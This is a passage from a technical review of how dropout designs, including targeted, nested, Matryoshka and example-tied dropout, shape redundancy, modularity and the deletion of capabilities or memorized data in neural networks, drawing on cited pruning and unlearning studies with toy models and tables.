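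In a network with little spare capacity, dropout may spread some features over more neurons and prevent others from being learned at all. If so, testing only whether a function survives deletion would miss the features that dropout crowded out during training.

### Modularity without a division of labour

Filan, Hod and colleagues (2020), in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, expected dropout to make networks harder to divide into parts, since it encourages each neuron to draw on many others. They found the reverse. They treated each network as a graph, with neurons as points and the sizes of the weights as the strengths of the connections. An algorithm then sorted the neurons into four clusters with strong connections inside each cluster and weak ones between them. Their measure of success, the n-cut, is

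n-cut = Σ (connection weight leaving the cluster) / (all connection weight attached to the cluster),

summed over the clusters. A lower value means a cleaner division. Dividing it by four gives roughly the share of connection weight that crosses a boundary.

The networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, and the researchers had pruned 90 percent of the weights. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothes, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of animals and vehicles.

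| Training images | n-cut without dropout | n-cut with dropout | Share crossing without dropout | Share crossing with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.00 | 1.84 | 50% | 46% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.88 | 1.73 | 47% | 43% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.06 | 1.84 | 52% | 46% |

The difference is consistent but small. Even with dropout, more than two fifths of the connection weight crosses a boundary, and the paper calls the trained networks rather monolithic. A follow-up, *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021), again found that dropout made such networks easier to divide. A larger convolutional network was typically no easier to divide than copies with randomly shuffled weights, unless it was trained with both dropout and pruning.

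Lange and colleagues had also predicted that dropout would lower modularity, but they too found that it rose. Their score, Q, is based on the similarity between units instead of the connections between them. For each group of units, they take the share of all similarity that lies within the group and subtract the share expected by chance, then add up the results across groups.

A small example shows how copying raises this score. Take four units in two pairs, and let the similarity be 0.5 within a pair and 0.2 between units from different pairs. Half of the similarity would fall within pairs by chance, so

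Q = 0.5 / (0.5 + 2 · 0.2) − 0.5 ≈ 0.06.

If the units in each pair are instead exact copies, with a similarity of 1, and nothing else changes, Q rises to 1/1.4 − 0.5 ≈ 0.21. There are still two pairs, and no unit has become more specialised, but each now has a spare. Lange and colleagues therefore write that the increase has little to do with what people ordinarily mean by a module, and suggest that near-copies may also explain the earlier clustering results.

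A part is functionally specialised if it does a job that other parts do not, and a score computed from weights or similarities cannot establish that. Of the four units in the example, one pair might carry a signal for cats and the other a signal for ships, so deleting a pair would remove one class. The pairs might instead detect horizontal and vertical edges, which both classes need, and Q would be the same in either case.

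Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested this by deleting clusters of neurons. They compared the effect of deleting each cluster, one layer at a time, with that of deleting random groups of the same number of neurons. More clusters were important to overall accuracy than expected by chance. To see whether a cluster served particular classes, they measured the gap between the accuracy drops in the most and least affected classes. With few exceptions, this gap was no larger than for random groups, and it was often smaller. They found this in several kinds of image network, including one they trained with dropout on CIFAR-10.

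Neurons in the same cluster tended to respond strongly to the same synthetic image. Hod and colleagues conclude that the clusters perform coherent sub-tasks, but that these sub-tasks don't correspond to individual classes. Deleting such a cluster would therefore be the wrong way to remove the ability to recognise cats, even if the cluster separates cleanly from the rest of the graph.

### Searching for the weights that one class needs

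Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, start from a function and search for the weights it needs. They freeze a trained network and attach a switch to every weight. They then train the switches to keep or delete weights, with a penalty for keeping them, so only weights that help with the chosen task tend to remain.

Researchers took a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and trained one set of switches for its weights on all ten classes and another on nine. The weights kept only by the ten-class set were, in effect, those needed only for the missing class. The researchers deleted these weights but left the connections to the class's output unit in place, so the deletion affected only the layers that detect features. Accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60 percent, while accuracy on the other classes fell only a little.

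That network used dropout in its last two convolutional layers. When Csordás and colleagues repeated the experiment without dropout, the deletions did less harm. They estimate that dropout made the performance drop roughly 30 to 40 percent larger per class, and conclude that the dropout-trained network depends more on class-specific modules. This is the most serious evidence against the simple view that dropout scatters function, because the experiment deleted parts of the network and measured the effect on each class separately.

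Such dependence can also arise without dropout. In ResNet-110, a much deeper network whose training recipe lists no dropout, the drop per class was close to 100 percent. Architecture can apparently matter more than the use of dropout.

### How far the findings fit together

Several of these findings can hold for the same network, as the cat and ship units show. Suppose that without dropout, one unit carries the cat signal, another carries the ship signal, and two are idle. With dropout, two units share each signal equally.

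| Measurement | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Cat signal lost after deleting one cat unit | all | half |
| Cat signal lost after a search for everything that only cats need | all | all |
| Groups of similar units | none | two pairs |

The second network looks scattered when tested by deleting single units, as Zhou and colleagues did, but modular when measured with a similarity score. A learned search removes the cat signal from either network. A network that only has to recognise ships needs neither of the cat units, so the penalty for keeping weights removes both. Redundancy protects the signal only when a deletion misses some of the copies.

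Zhou and colleagues deleted channels from AlexNet's fifth layer, which had no dropout. Deleting the five channels that mattered most to a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and deleting ten lowered it by more than 40. Deleting the same number at random made almost no difference. So even without dropout in that layer, accuracy on a class can survive many random deletions and still depend heavily on a few particular channels.

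Csordás and colleagues found that the learned search did more damage with dropout than without it, whereas the example predicts equal damage. Near-copies alone cannot explain that difference. Dropout may lead classes to share fewer features, leaving less for a class once its own weights are removed. Alternatively, the search may delete more of a dropout-trained network than it needs to. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

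Hod and colleagues found little class-specific function in clusters of neurons, while Csordás and colleagues found a good deal of it in individual weights. Both results can be right, since a neuron may help recognise every class while some of its weights matter to only one. In that case, dropout could make neurons less class-specific and weights more so. This remains a guess, because none of these studies deleted both clusters and individual weights from the same pair of networks, one trained with dropout and one without.

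The form of the redundancy is also unsettled. Lange and colleagues saw near-copies in networks that had plenty of units for an easy task. A network with more to learn would benefit more from the overlapping codes that Srivastava and colleagues expected. Deleting one of two copies leaves the other intact, while deleting part of an overlapping code may slightly weaken several features.

### Small and older networks

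Most of this evidence comes from networks that are tiny by today's standards. Proca and colleagues used layers of ten neurons, Lange and colleagues used layers of 64, and Bereska and colleagues used at most 128. AlexNet is larger, but its design dates from 2012. For transformers, the evidence on deleting single components after dropout comes mainly from the translation models trained with DropHead, which are also small and were not tested separately on different subjects.

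There are few natural comparisons among large language models because, as Liu and colleagues note, recent open ones such as LLaMA have no reported dropout. Repeating Zhou and colleagues' experiment at this scale would require training a large model twice.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how concentrated function is in a current model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has about 32 billion weights. The researchers ranked neurons by how much they contributed to particular tasks, then deleted the highest-ranked ones, from the top 0.05 percent up to the top 5 percent. Deletions lowered accuracy on tasks from the same domain 2.6 to 12.9 times as much as on tasks from other domains. The chosen neurons were therefore fairly selective, like the components found by learned search in small image networks, although nobody had assigned them to a domain in advance.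 Without a version of the model trained with dropout for comparison, these results can't show whether dropout would have made such neurons less selective, as the AlexNet deletions suggest, or more selective, as the deletions by Csordás and colleagues suggest.

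## Does redundancy defeat the removal of a chosen capability?

Adding a second capability to the toy model shows how redundancy could defeat removal. Suppose four components each carry both virology and recipes, as a head or a layer can, with a weight of 0.2 per component for each capability. Deleting any of the six possible pairs of components lowers both sums from 0.8 to 0.4 and raises both losses from 0.04 to 0.36, so it harms recipes exactly as much as virology. A developer who wants to remove virology completely, raising its loss to 1, has to delete all four components and loses recipes as well.

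Uniform dropout favours spreading each capability over all the components. Suppose a network has eight components, each of which survives a training step with probability 0.5. If virology uses four of them and recipes use the other four, the expected training loss is 0.20 for each capability. If both use all eight, it falls to 1/9, or about 0.11, because using more components makes the output vary less.

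However, redundancy alone would not stop the developer. If four components carried virology and nothing else, deleting all four would remove virology without affecting recipes. The table compares the two arrangements with one in between, where two components have weights of 0.3 for virology and 0.1 for recipes, and the other two have the reverse.

| Arrangement | Components deleted | Virology loss | Recipe loss |
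|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three | none | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Four components share both equally | any two | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Four components share both equally | all four | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Four components share both unequally | the two with most virology | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Four components for each capability | three of virology's four | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Four components for each capability | all of virology's four | 1.00 | 0.04 |

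When capabilities use separate components, as with the cat and ship units, redundancy only makes the search for those components longer. Deletion harms other capabilities when the components that hold the copies also support them. The argument against removal therefore depends on both redundancy and sharing, and an experiment that measures only one of them can't confirm it.

### Copies that serve only the target

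Some networks come fairly close to using separate neurons for separate capabilities. *Zero-shot Class Unlearning via Layer-wise Relevance Analysis and Neuronal Path Perturbation* (2024) describes removing a class from an image classifier by disturbing the neurons most relevant to it. The number of neurons required seemed to depend on how redundantly the network represented the class. But in networks trained on four datasets, the overlap between the neurons most relevant to two different classes in a fully connected layer was below 0.5, and disrupting one class largely spared the others.

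Language models can have several sets of weights for a single fact. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* looked for the heads and neurons that a model needs to answer one question in one format, such as an open question, a multiple-choice question or a true-or-false statement. In a 7-billion-parameter model, zeroing the components found for a country's official language in one format reduced accuracy on that fact in that format by 29 to 89 percent, depending on the format. Accuracy fell by no more than 8 percent for the same fact in other formats or for other facts in the same format.

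That is selective, but the fact remained reachable. In a similar experiment with Gemma-2-9B, on which country a landmark is in, deletion lowered accuracy by 20 to 72 percent when the model answered directly, but by only 12 to 30 percent when it wrote out its reasoning first. The reasoning apparently drew on weights that belonged to other formats. Deleting the most damaging of those other sets of weights lowered accuracy by at most 8 percent in direct answers and by 11 to 31 percent in answers with reasoning.

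The researchers distinguish these sets from interchangeable copies because each mainly serves its own format. The practical problem for a developer is much the same, since a deletion can pass a test in the format used to find the components and still leave the fact available through another set.

### Does dropout make removal harder?

Liu, Bauer and Manning found that dropout made facts harder to edit by changing the weights, which supports the part of the argument about copies. Dropout made little difference to edits of internal representations, perhaps because these edits can act after the network has combined the copies. But the experiment changed facts rather than deleting them, and it doesn't show whether the copies share components with anything else.

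Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, came closer to a test of removal and got the opposite of what they expected. They tried to delete the ability to write computer code from several language models while keeping general text. For each neuron, they calculated

score = (average size of its output on code) / (average size of its output on general text + a small constant).

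They deleted the 2 percent of neurons with the highest scores, recalculated the scores on the damaged model, and repeated this for 50 steps until no neurons were left. Recalculating helps because backup components can become active after a deletion.

Three of the model families were trained with dropout at a rate of 0.1, and Pythia was trained without it. Pochinkov and Schoots expected dropout to produce more redundancy and so make code harder to separate. The table shows, in percentage points, the largest gap they found during pruning between the drop in accuracy on code and the drop on general text. "Attention neurons" are individual numbers inside the attention heads.

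| Model | Dropout | Gap when pruning MLP neurons | Gap when pruning attention neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 0.1 | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 0.1 | 58.3 | 41.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | none | 46.2 | 46.6 |

Code was easiest to separate in the models trained with dropout, as long as the researchers pruned MLP neurons. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout made those neurons more task-specific.

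The models differ in more than dropout, though. They were trained on different text, OPT uses a different activation function, and RoBERTa fills in missing words instead of continuing a passage. Any of these differences could affect how separable code is. Comparing MLP and attention neurons within one model avoids some of these differences, and there the gap differs by 11 to 31 points in the three models with dropout and hardly at all in Pythia. But Pythia is still the only family without dropout, so another of its features could be responsible.

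Their results also fit the view that sharing is the obstacle. Python was harder to separate from other code than code was from general text. In image classifiers, birds were easy to separate from everything else. Removing a single class worked even better. In a classifier with 100 classes, pruning lowered accuracy on rockets from 93.9 percent to zero, but lowered accuracy on the other classes only from 89.8 to 89.4 percent. A model retrained without rockets scored 90.1 percent on the other classes.

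Removing code was much less selective. In the largest OPT model, with 6.7 billion weights, cutting accuracy on code by about 80 percent also cut accuracy on general text by 20 percent. When perplexity on code had risen 64-fold (a loss increase of 4.16), perplexity on general text had doubled (an increase of 0.69). The difference is large, but few developers would accept that much damage to performance on general text. Without a filtered model for comparison, it is also unclear how much of the increase on code comes from forgetting.

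### How dropout could reduce sharing

The toy model assumes that a component can carry two capabilities without mixing them up. This is plausible for a layer but less so for a neuron, which outputs a single number. If that number rises for both viruses and recipes, the rest of the network can distinguish them only by using other neurons.

In *Superposition and dropout*, Pona (2023) trained very small networks to compress several features into fewer neurons and then reconstruct them. Without dropout, when features rarely occurred together, a network with two neurons represented all five features by letting them overlap. With a dropout rate of 0.4, it never represented all five, and the features it kept lined up with individual neurons.

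The proposed explanation is that spreading a feature over many neurons exposes it to more disturbance. If each neuron is dropped with probability p, a feature that uses n neurons keeps all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 0.4, that is 60 percent for one neuron, 22 percent for three and 8 percent for five. Srivastava and colleagues' reasoning about codes suggests that spreading protects the feature, since losing one neuron out of five does little harm if the other four are enough to recover it. Which effect is larger may depend on how much spare capacity the network has. Pona's networks had none, and dropout at this rate also made them worse at the task.

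However, dropout encouraged a little overlap when some features mattered more than others and many occurred at once. Pona calls the explanations mostly speculative and did not test transformers. Still, if dropout usually reduces overlap, it could help removal, because deleting a neuron does less damage to other capabilities when fewer unrelated features share it. This could account for Pochinkov and Schoots's result, and perhaps for the class-specific weights that Csordás and colleagues found.

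Both patterns could occur in one transformer. A reader of Pona's post suggested in a comment that dropout might reduce overlap within each MLP but increase duplication across MLPs. Deleting a neuron would then be fairly selective, but it wouldn't fully remove the capability because other layers would still have it. Nobody seems to have checked this.

There is also indirect evidence that surplus weights make removal harder. *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning* (2023) reports that pruning a network before removing data from it brings the result much closer to retraining from scratch without the data. However, the paper used approximate unlearning methods instead of deleting chosen components. Pruning also isn't simply the reverse of dropout, because it reduces a network's capacity as well as its redundancy.

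A direct test would train two models, identical except that only one uses structured dropout such as LayerDrop, and then try to remove the same capability from both. No such experiment appears to have been published. Dropout seems to make facts harder to edit through the weights, and it may make neurons more specific to a task. It is unknown whether dropout makes clean removal easier or harder overall.

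### Redundancy without dropout

Models trained without dropout can also tolerate deletions, so leaving it out, as most developers of large language models already do, may not avoid the problem. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) skipped each of the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B in turn and measured the loss on a broad collection of text. Only the first layer was crucial, and skipping any other raised perplexity almost imperceptibly.

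"Almost imperceptibly" is a judgement from a graph whose scale also has to fit the first layer's much larger effect. Elhoushi and colleagues found that leaving out just the last layer of an ordinary model raised the loss considerably, so tolerance probably varies between models. An average over mixed text could also hide the complete loss of a rare skill. Still, the experiment shows that a network can come close to meeting the retain condition for nearly every layer without any dropout. Pythia is also the model family in which Pochinkov and Schoots found code hardest to separate by pruning MLP neurons.

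To study particular facts, McGrath and colleagues gave a 7-billion-weight model 1,209 prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each attention layer, they calculated how much its output directly added to the score of the model's preferred next token. They then replaced that output with the same layer's output on other prompts and measured how the later layers changed.

For most prompts and layers, the score fell by less than the deleted layer had added. In the middle of the network, changes in later layers made up for about 70 percent of the lost score. In one example, attention layer 20 contributed more after the researchers deleted attention layer 18.

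An earlier team had seen similar backup behaviour in GPT-2 Small and suspected that dropout had caused it. Dropout can't be necessary, since McGrath and colleagues found the behaviour in a model trained without it. They guess, but didn't test, that gradient descent itself occasionally breaks a component during training, which would reward the network for having a replacement.

The figure of 70 percent probably overstates how much of a fact the other layers can supply. Part of the compensation comes from late MLP layers that normally reduce the leading token's score, and reduce it less when it is already lower. Suppose several layers together add 5 to the score for "baseball" and a late MLP cancels 40 percent of it, leaving 3. Deleting a layer that adds 2 leaves 3 before the cancellation and 1.8 after it. The score drops by 1.2 instead of 2 because the MLP cancels less, even though no other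 layer supplies more of the fact.

This difference matters for removal because a developer has to find and delete a backup but can keep a layer that merely cancels less. In early layers, more of the compensation came from attention. At layer 23 of 32, almost all of it came from the MLPs' weaker cancellation, and the size of the layer's direct contribution explained 92 percent of the variance in the compensation.

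Self-repair can make an ablation understate a component's role, so a search that ranks components by how much damage deleting them causes may miss both a component and its backup. Only deleting both would show that the network needs at least one of them.

### Layers that correct their neighbours

Layers also adjust to one another when no component has been deleted. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what different layers add to the residual stream using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two contributions point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. In five of the seven model families studied, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions averaged about −0.2 over about 100,000 tokens of text. Layers further apart showed no such opposition.

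The researchers scaled the earlier layer's contribution up and down to check that the next layer was responding to it. Doubling the contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. When they removed it, the similarity could become positive, most strongly in early layers, meaning the next layer added some of what was missing. Patrawala and colleagues warn that removing a whole contribution puts the model in a state that never occurs in ordinary use, and that this compensation may have a separate cause.

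Where this correction occurred, the next layer tended to cancel some parts of the previous layer's contribution almost completely and to strengthen others by about half. The researchers suggest that one layer adds several possible interpretations of a token and the next, with more context, removes the wrong ones. If this is right, deleting a layer removes information and also leaves the next layer correcting for a contribution that is no longer there.

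Untrained models didn't have this pattern. In OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5 percent of training and had begun to appear by 21 percent. It was also absent from the finished GPT-2 and Phi models, both of which have dropout after their attention and MLP blocks. Patrawala and colleagues tentatively link its absence to dropout. Dropout might well reduce co-adaptation here in the ordinary way, by making one layer depend less closely on what another has just written. But two families are weak evidence, and they may differ from the other five in other ways.

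### Memorized stories and random strings

These experiments show that redundancy can arise without dropout. Sharing can also arise without it, as *Memorization Sinks* found when it tried to delete memorized text from a model after ordinary training. The model had 24 layers and 344 million weights, and its training data included 20,000 short children's stories that appeared once each and 100 that appeared 128 times. A second version of the experiment attached strings of random tokens, known as canaries, to the 100 repeated stories.

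They then searched for the neurons responsible for the memorized text in two ways. They learned a pruning mask with a penalty that favored small masks, and they used integrated gradients, which estimates each neuron's contribution by adding up gradients as the neuron's activity changes from a baseline to its actual value. After ranking the neurons in each layer, they deleted a chosen share of them and measured how much the loss rose on the memorized text and on new stories.

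Integrated gradients removed the random strings very effectively, with little damage to performance on new stories, but was much less effective on ordinary repeated stories. Pruning caused some forgetting in both cases, but it was hard to avoid general damage, especially when removing the ordinary stories. During training, the loss on the repeated stories had fallen at the same time as the loss on new ones, so there was no separate period in which the model only memorized.

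The setting is artificial because the repeated stories make up 12,800 of the 32,800 training sequences, or 39 percent, far more than one would expect in normal data. Training with the repetitions also gave a lower loss on new stories than training without them, so some of the damage from deletion might have occurred in a filtered model as well. The comparison with random strings is still informative because the number of repetitions was the same. It suggests that memorized text is harder to remove when it resembles everything else the model has learned.

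*Memorization Sinks* also contains a theorem about why this happens. In its setup, each input has a general part, which it shares with other text, and a private part, which identifies it uniquely. A network could memorize a story through a connection that uses only the private part, and deleting that connection would affect nothing else. Or it could memorize the story by slightly changing the connections it already uses for general language. The theorem states that, under certain assumptions, training does not end at the first solution.

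The reason is the same tendency toward small squared weights that spreads weights under dropout, but here gradient descent produces it. For a two-layer linear network with a suitable starting point, gradient descent in very small steps finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights when the two layers are combined into one. Putting a large change into one new connection increases this sum more than spreading it over existing connections, provided those are not already large.

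Suppose the network has three general directions, each with a strength of 0.1, and memorizing the story requires a change of size 1.5. If the change is stored entirely in a new direction, the sum of squared strengths is 3 × 0.1² + 1.5² = 2.28. If it is divided equally among the three existing directions and the new one, each gains 0.375, and the sum falls to 3 × 0.475² + 0.375² = 0.82. Training therefore need not stop at the separate solution, even though that solution fits the data perfectly.

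The original toy model behaves in much the same way. Without dropout, it can reach zero loss with all its weight in one unit. But the four weights enter the sum identically, so their gradients are identical, and if they all start at zero, they grow together until each reaches 0.25. If the units carry a second capability, it spreads in the same way, and deleting two units raises the loss on both capabilities from 0 to 0.25. The spread is not always even, because in a network with more layers, as with attention heads, a unit that gets ahead early can increase its lead.

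The theorem applies only to a linear network and a single memorized example, and it assumes that the entangled solution is available and still fits all the other examples. It rules out the perfectly separate solution but doesn't show how much a real transformer mixes memorized and general knowledge.

Confining a capability to particular components seems to require some link between the data and those components. *Memorization Sinks* describes a training method in which a story's identity determines its memorization neurons. Isolation weakened when the researchers scrambled that identity in half of the story's repetitions.

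## Which dropout designs concentrate function instead of scattering it?

*Memorization Sinks* switches memorization neurons off on most training sequences, so its training method is a kind of dropout. Unlike uniform dropout, which spreads function across the network, it concentrates function in chosen neurons. Which effect a dropout design has depends on whether it drops all components at the same rate and whether its mask depends on the training example.

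Uniform dropout uses one rate and ignores the example. Targeted dropout, nested dropout and Matryoshka training also ignore the example, but they favour some components over others. They concentrate function, but they concentrate every function in the same place. Example-tied dropout, memorization sinks and a 2026 successor called NULLs keep some neurons on for all data and tie the rest to particular examples or documents. Only these designs give different data different places to settle. (One could also tie every neuron to particular examples at equal rates, but then no neuron would learn from all the data.)

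### Unequal rates in the toy model

In the four-unit toy model, each unit's weight is proportional to its odds of surviving a training step. Suppose one unit survives with probability 0.9 and the other three with probability 0.5. The odds are 9 for the first unit and 1 for each of the others, for a total of 12. Dividing each unit's odds by one plus this total gives weights of 9/13 for the first unit and 1/13 for each of the others.

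| Units deleted | Sum of the remaining weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| none | 12/13 | 0.006 |
| one of the three others | 11/13 | 0.024 |
| all three others | 9/13 | 0.095 |
| the favoured unit | 3/13 | 0.592 |

With uniform dropout at 0.5, deleting any unit raised the loss to 0.16. When one unit has a higher survival probability than the other three, the network depends heavily on that unit and very little on the others. As that unit's survival probability approaches 1, its odds of survival grow without limit and it takes all the weight.

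This design concentrates function but does not separate one capability from another. If the same four units also carry recipes, each unit has the same survival rate on recipes as on virology, so both capabilities are distributed across the units in the same proportions. Deleting the favoured unit raises the loss on each capability to 0.592.

### Targeted dropout

To shrink a network, engineers often delete its smallest weights, or the units with the smallest weights, assuming that these matter least. In *Learning Sparse Networks Using Targeted Dropout*, Gomez, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained networks to make this assumption true. At each training step, they ranked the weights by size, took the smallest fraction γ as candidates, and dropped each candidate with probability α. With γ = 0.75 and α = 0.5, this drops about 37.5 percent of the weights at each step. Candidates are sometimes kept,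 so one that becomes useful can grow large enough to leave the group.

To explain the effect, they imagine a network that averages the outputs of two subnetworks, each able to give the right answer alone. If dropout disturbs only the second subnetwork, it sometimes spoils an answer that the first already gets right. Training can prevent this by shrinking the second subnetwork's output weights towards zero. The process reinforces itself because smaller weights are more likely to remain candidates for dropout.

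In a small test on CIFAR-10, deleting the smallest 75 percent of the weights lowered the accuracy of an ordinary network with ten hidden units from 38.1 to 26.1 percent. Accuracy stayed at 40.1 percent in a network of the same size trained with targeted dropout. In another test, whole units were deleted, smallest first, from trained versions of ResNet-32, a much deeper image classifier. The table shows accuracy in percent; guessing would give 10. The targeted version used γ = 0.75 and α = 0.9.

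| Share of units deleted | No dropout | Uniform dropout, rate 0.25 | Targeted dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.7 | 92.4 | 89.8 |
| 10% | 90.1 | 67.5 | 90.2 |
| 20% | 80.3 | 25.1 | 89.8 |
| 50% | 12.6 | 10.0 | 90.1 |
| 70% | 11.7 | 10.0 | 90.0 |
| 80% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 34.2 |

Targeted dropout lowered the intact network's accuracy by about four points, but accuracy then held steady until deletion went past the 75 percent of units that training had targeted. Beyond that point it collapsed, so the function was evidently concentrated in the remaining quarter.

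Uniform dropout did worse than no dropout, as one would expect if it spreads function to even the smallest units. But Morcos and colleagues found that networks kept nearly all their accuracy up to the trained drop rate, which is hard to reconcile with the collapse at 20 percent. Their networks had only two hidden layers, though, and small losses may compound in a deeper network. When Gomez and colleagues deleted individual weights instead of units, uniform dropout helped slightly at moderate levels of deletion and hurt only above 60 percent.

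Anyone who wants to pick components before training needs to know whether the favoured quarter has to be a particular one. Gomez and colleagues tested this by deleting a random part of a network before training and training only what was left. With 75 percent of the units deleted, ResNet-32 reached 90.5 percent accuracy, against 90.8 percent for a version of targeted dropout that phases in gradually. The gap was wider for another network on a harder task with 100 classes, where the accuracies were 49.0 and 52.6 percent. An arbitrary set of units can therefore reach most of the accuracy of targeted dropout if it is large enough.

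All these tests deleted the disfavoured part of the network, so they show that the favoured part is sufficient. But deleting the favoured part removes a capability only if the rest of the network can't supply it. In the toy model, the three disfavoured units still have a quarter of the total weight.

### Nested dropout and Matryoshka representations

Rippel, Gelbart and Adams (2014), in *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout*, put the units in a fixed order. They worked with autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a short code and then reconstruct the input from it. For a code of K units, each training step draws a number b with probability

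p(b) = ρ^(b−1) · (1 − ρ),

keeps units 1 to b, and drops the rest. Unit j therefore survives with probability ρ^(j−1). If ρ = 0.9, the first unit is always present, the tenth is present 39 percent of the time and the fiftieth 0.6 percent of the time. A surviving unit can also count on all the earlier ones being there. *Ordering Dimensions with Nested Dropout Normalizing Flows* (2020) contrasts this with ordinary dropout, which drops each unit independently.

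The first units come to carry the most important information. Suppose the input is two unrelated signals with variances of 4 and 1, and the code has two units. With both units present, the network can reconstruct the input perfectly however it divides the signals between them. When only the first unit is kept, the squared error is 1 if that unit carries the strong signal and 4 if it carries the weak one. If it carries a mixture, the error is in between, so training puts the strong signal in the first unit.

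For autoencoders with a linear decoder, Rippel and colleagues prove that every best solution under nested dropout is also a best solution without it, so the ordering does not reduce quality. With one further constraint, the solution is unique and matches that of principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the next, and so on. An ordinary autoencoder finds only an arbitrary mixture of these directions.

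*Matryoshka Representation Learning* (2022) replaces the random draw with a sum of losses. It trains an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises an image or a text, so that its first part is useful by itself. For an embedding of 2,048 numbers, the training objective might add up the losses from using only the first 8, the first 16, the first 32 and so on, doubling up to the full length, for nine losses in all. The first eight numbers contribute to all nine losses, while the last 1,024 contribute to only one.

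This produces some order. *Peeling the Matryoshka* (2026) examined three text-embedding models trained only for search and found that the length of the retained part of an embedding corresponds to depth in a hierarchy of concepts. Controls that shuffled or reversed the numbers in the embedding showed that this effect depends on their order. But *SpecMRL* (2026) points out that the training objective does not explicitly guarantee that more informative features come first.

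The objective also does not keep the same information out of the later numbers. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* tested this on ResNet50, an image classifier whose last hidden layer has 2,048 neurons. The researchers trained a new linear classifier on the outputs of some of these neurons and compared its accuracy with that of a classifier using the whole layer. In an ordinary ResNet50, a random 20 percent of the neurons came within 5 percent of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10.

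Randomly chosen neurons also did well in a ResNet50 with Matryoshka training. The first neurons had an advantage only when the researchers used very few. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) reports something similar for text models, where keeping randomly chosen numbers from an embedding instead of the first ones did not affect the study's results.

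An embedding can be both ordered and redundant. Matryoshka training penalises the network if the first eight numbers are uninformative, but it has no penalty for repeating their content among the other 2,040, and a wide layer has room for that repetition. In the ResNet50 test, the redundancy largely disappeared when the last hidden layer was narrowed to eight neurons. Deleting the front of a wide Matryoshka embedding could therefore leave much of its information available to a newly trained classifier.

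### Example-tied dropout

A dropout mask can send different data to different neurons only if it depends on the data. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), Maini, Mozer and colleagues tied the mask to individual training images. They had trained an image classifier on data with some wrong labels and searched for the neurons behind each prediction. On average, deleting 5.1 neurons or channels was enough to change the prediction for a mislabelled image, compared with 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. These neurons were scattered over many layers, so the researchers looked for a way to choose their location in advance.

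Their method, example-tied dropout, works as follows in each layer:

1. A fraction p_gen of the neurons is always on. These are the generalization neurons.
2. Each training image gets a fixed subset of the remaining neurons, whose size depends on a second setting, p_mem. These memorization neurons are on whenever that image comes up, and the image's other memorization neurons stay off.
3. After training, all the memorization neurons are switched off.

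Maini and colleagues gave 10 percent of the training images a random wrong label, so accuracy on these labels measures memorization. They trained ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after they switched off the memorization neurons.

| Data | Wrong labels, before → after | Correct labels, before → after | New images, before → after |
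|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 → 0.1 | 100 → 99.2 | 99.0 → 99.3 |
| SVHN | 99.6 → 1.4 | 99.9 → 95.8 | 89.5 → 89.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3 → 3.1 | 99.9 → 90.8 | 79.3 → 82.7 |

A network that had never seen the wrong labels would still match a few of them by mistake. After the deletion, the CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 17.3 percent of new images. If these errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 1.9 percent of its answers will match any given wrong label. The same estimate gives 1.2 percent for SVHN and 0.1 percent for MNIST. The measured figures are close to these, so the network seems to retain little memorization of the wrong labels.

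Accuracy on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 training images fell, but accuracy on new images rose. Most of the training images that the network no longer classified correctly were ambiguous, unusual or wrongly labelled in the original data, and the network had probably memorized many of these too.

The researchers compared example-tied dropout with standard dropout and with a sparse network that had only 40 percent of its weights. On CIFAR-10, the standard dropout and sparse networks learned 99.5 and 99.8 percent of the wrong labels, respectively, so neither dropping neurons at random nor having fewer weights prevented memorization. The researchers measured these networks only intact, so the comparison does not test whether one could have deleted the memorized labels from them.

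With p_mem at 0.2, raising p_gen, the proportion of generalization neurons, from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the remaining accuracy on correct labels from 86.9 to 95.0 percent, but also increased accuracy on wrong labels from 2.8 to 6.9 percent. More generalization neurons preserve more of what the network should keep, but they also leave more room for memorization outside the designated neurons.

In *FairDropout*, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025) applied the method to larger networks that had learned misleading shortcuts. One task was to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs, where blond men made up about 1 percent of the training data. In one experiment, switching off the memorization neurons raised accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy from about 45 to about 80 percent. In a broader benchmark, the gain over ordinary training on the same photographs was smaller, from 69.1 to 75.6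 percent. They did not establish whether the generalization neurons memorize less.

### From images to documents

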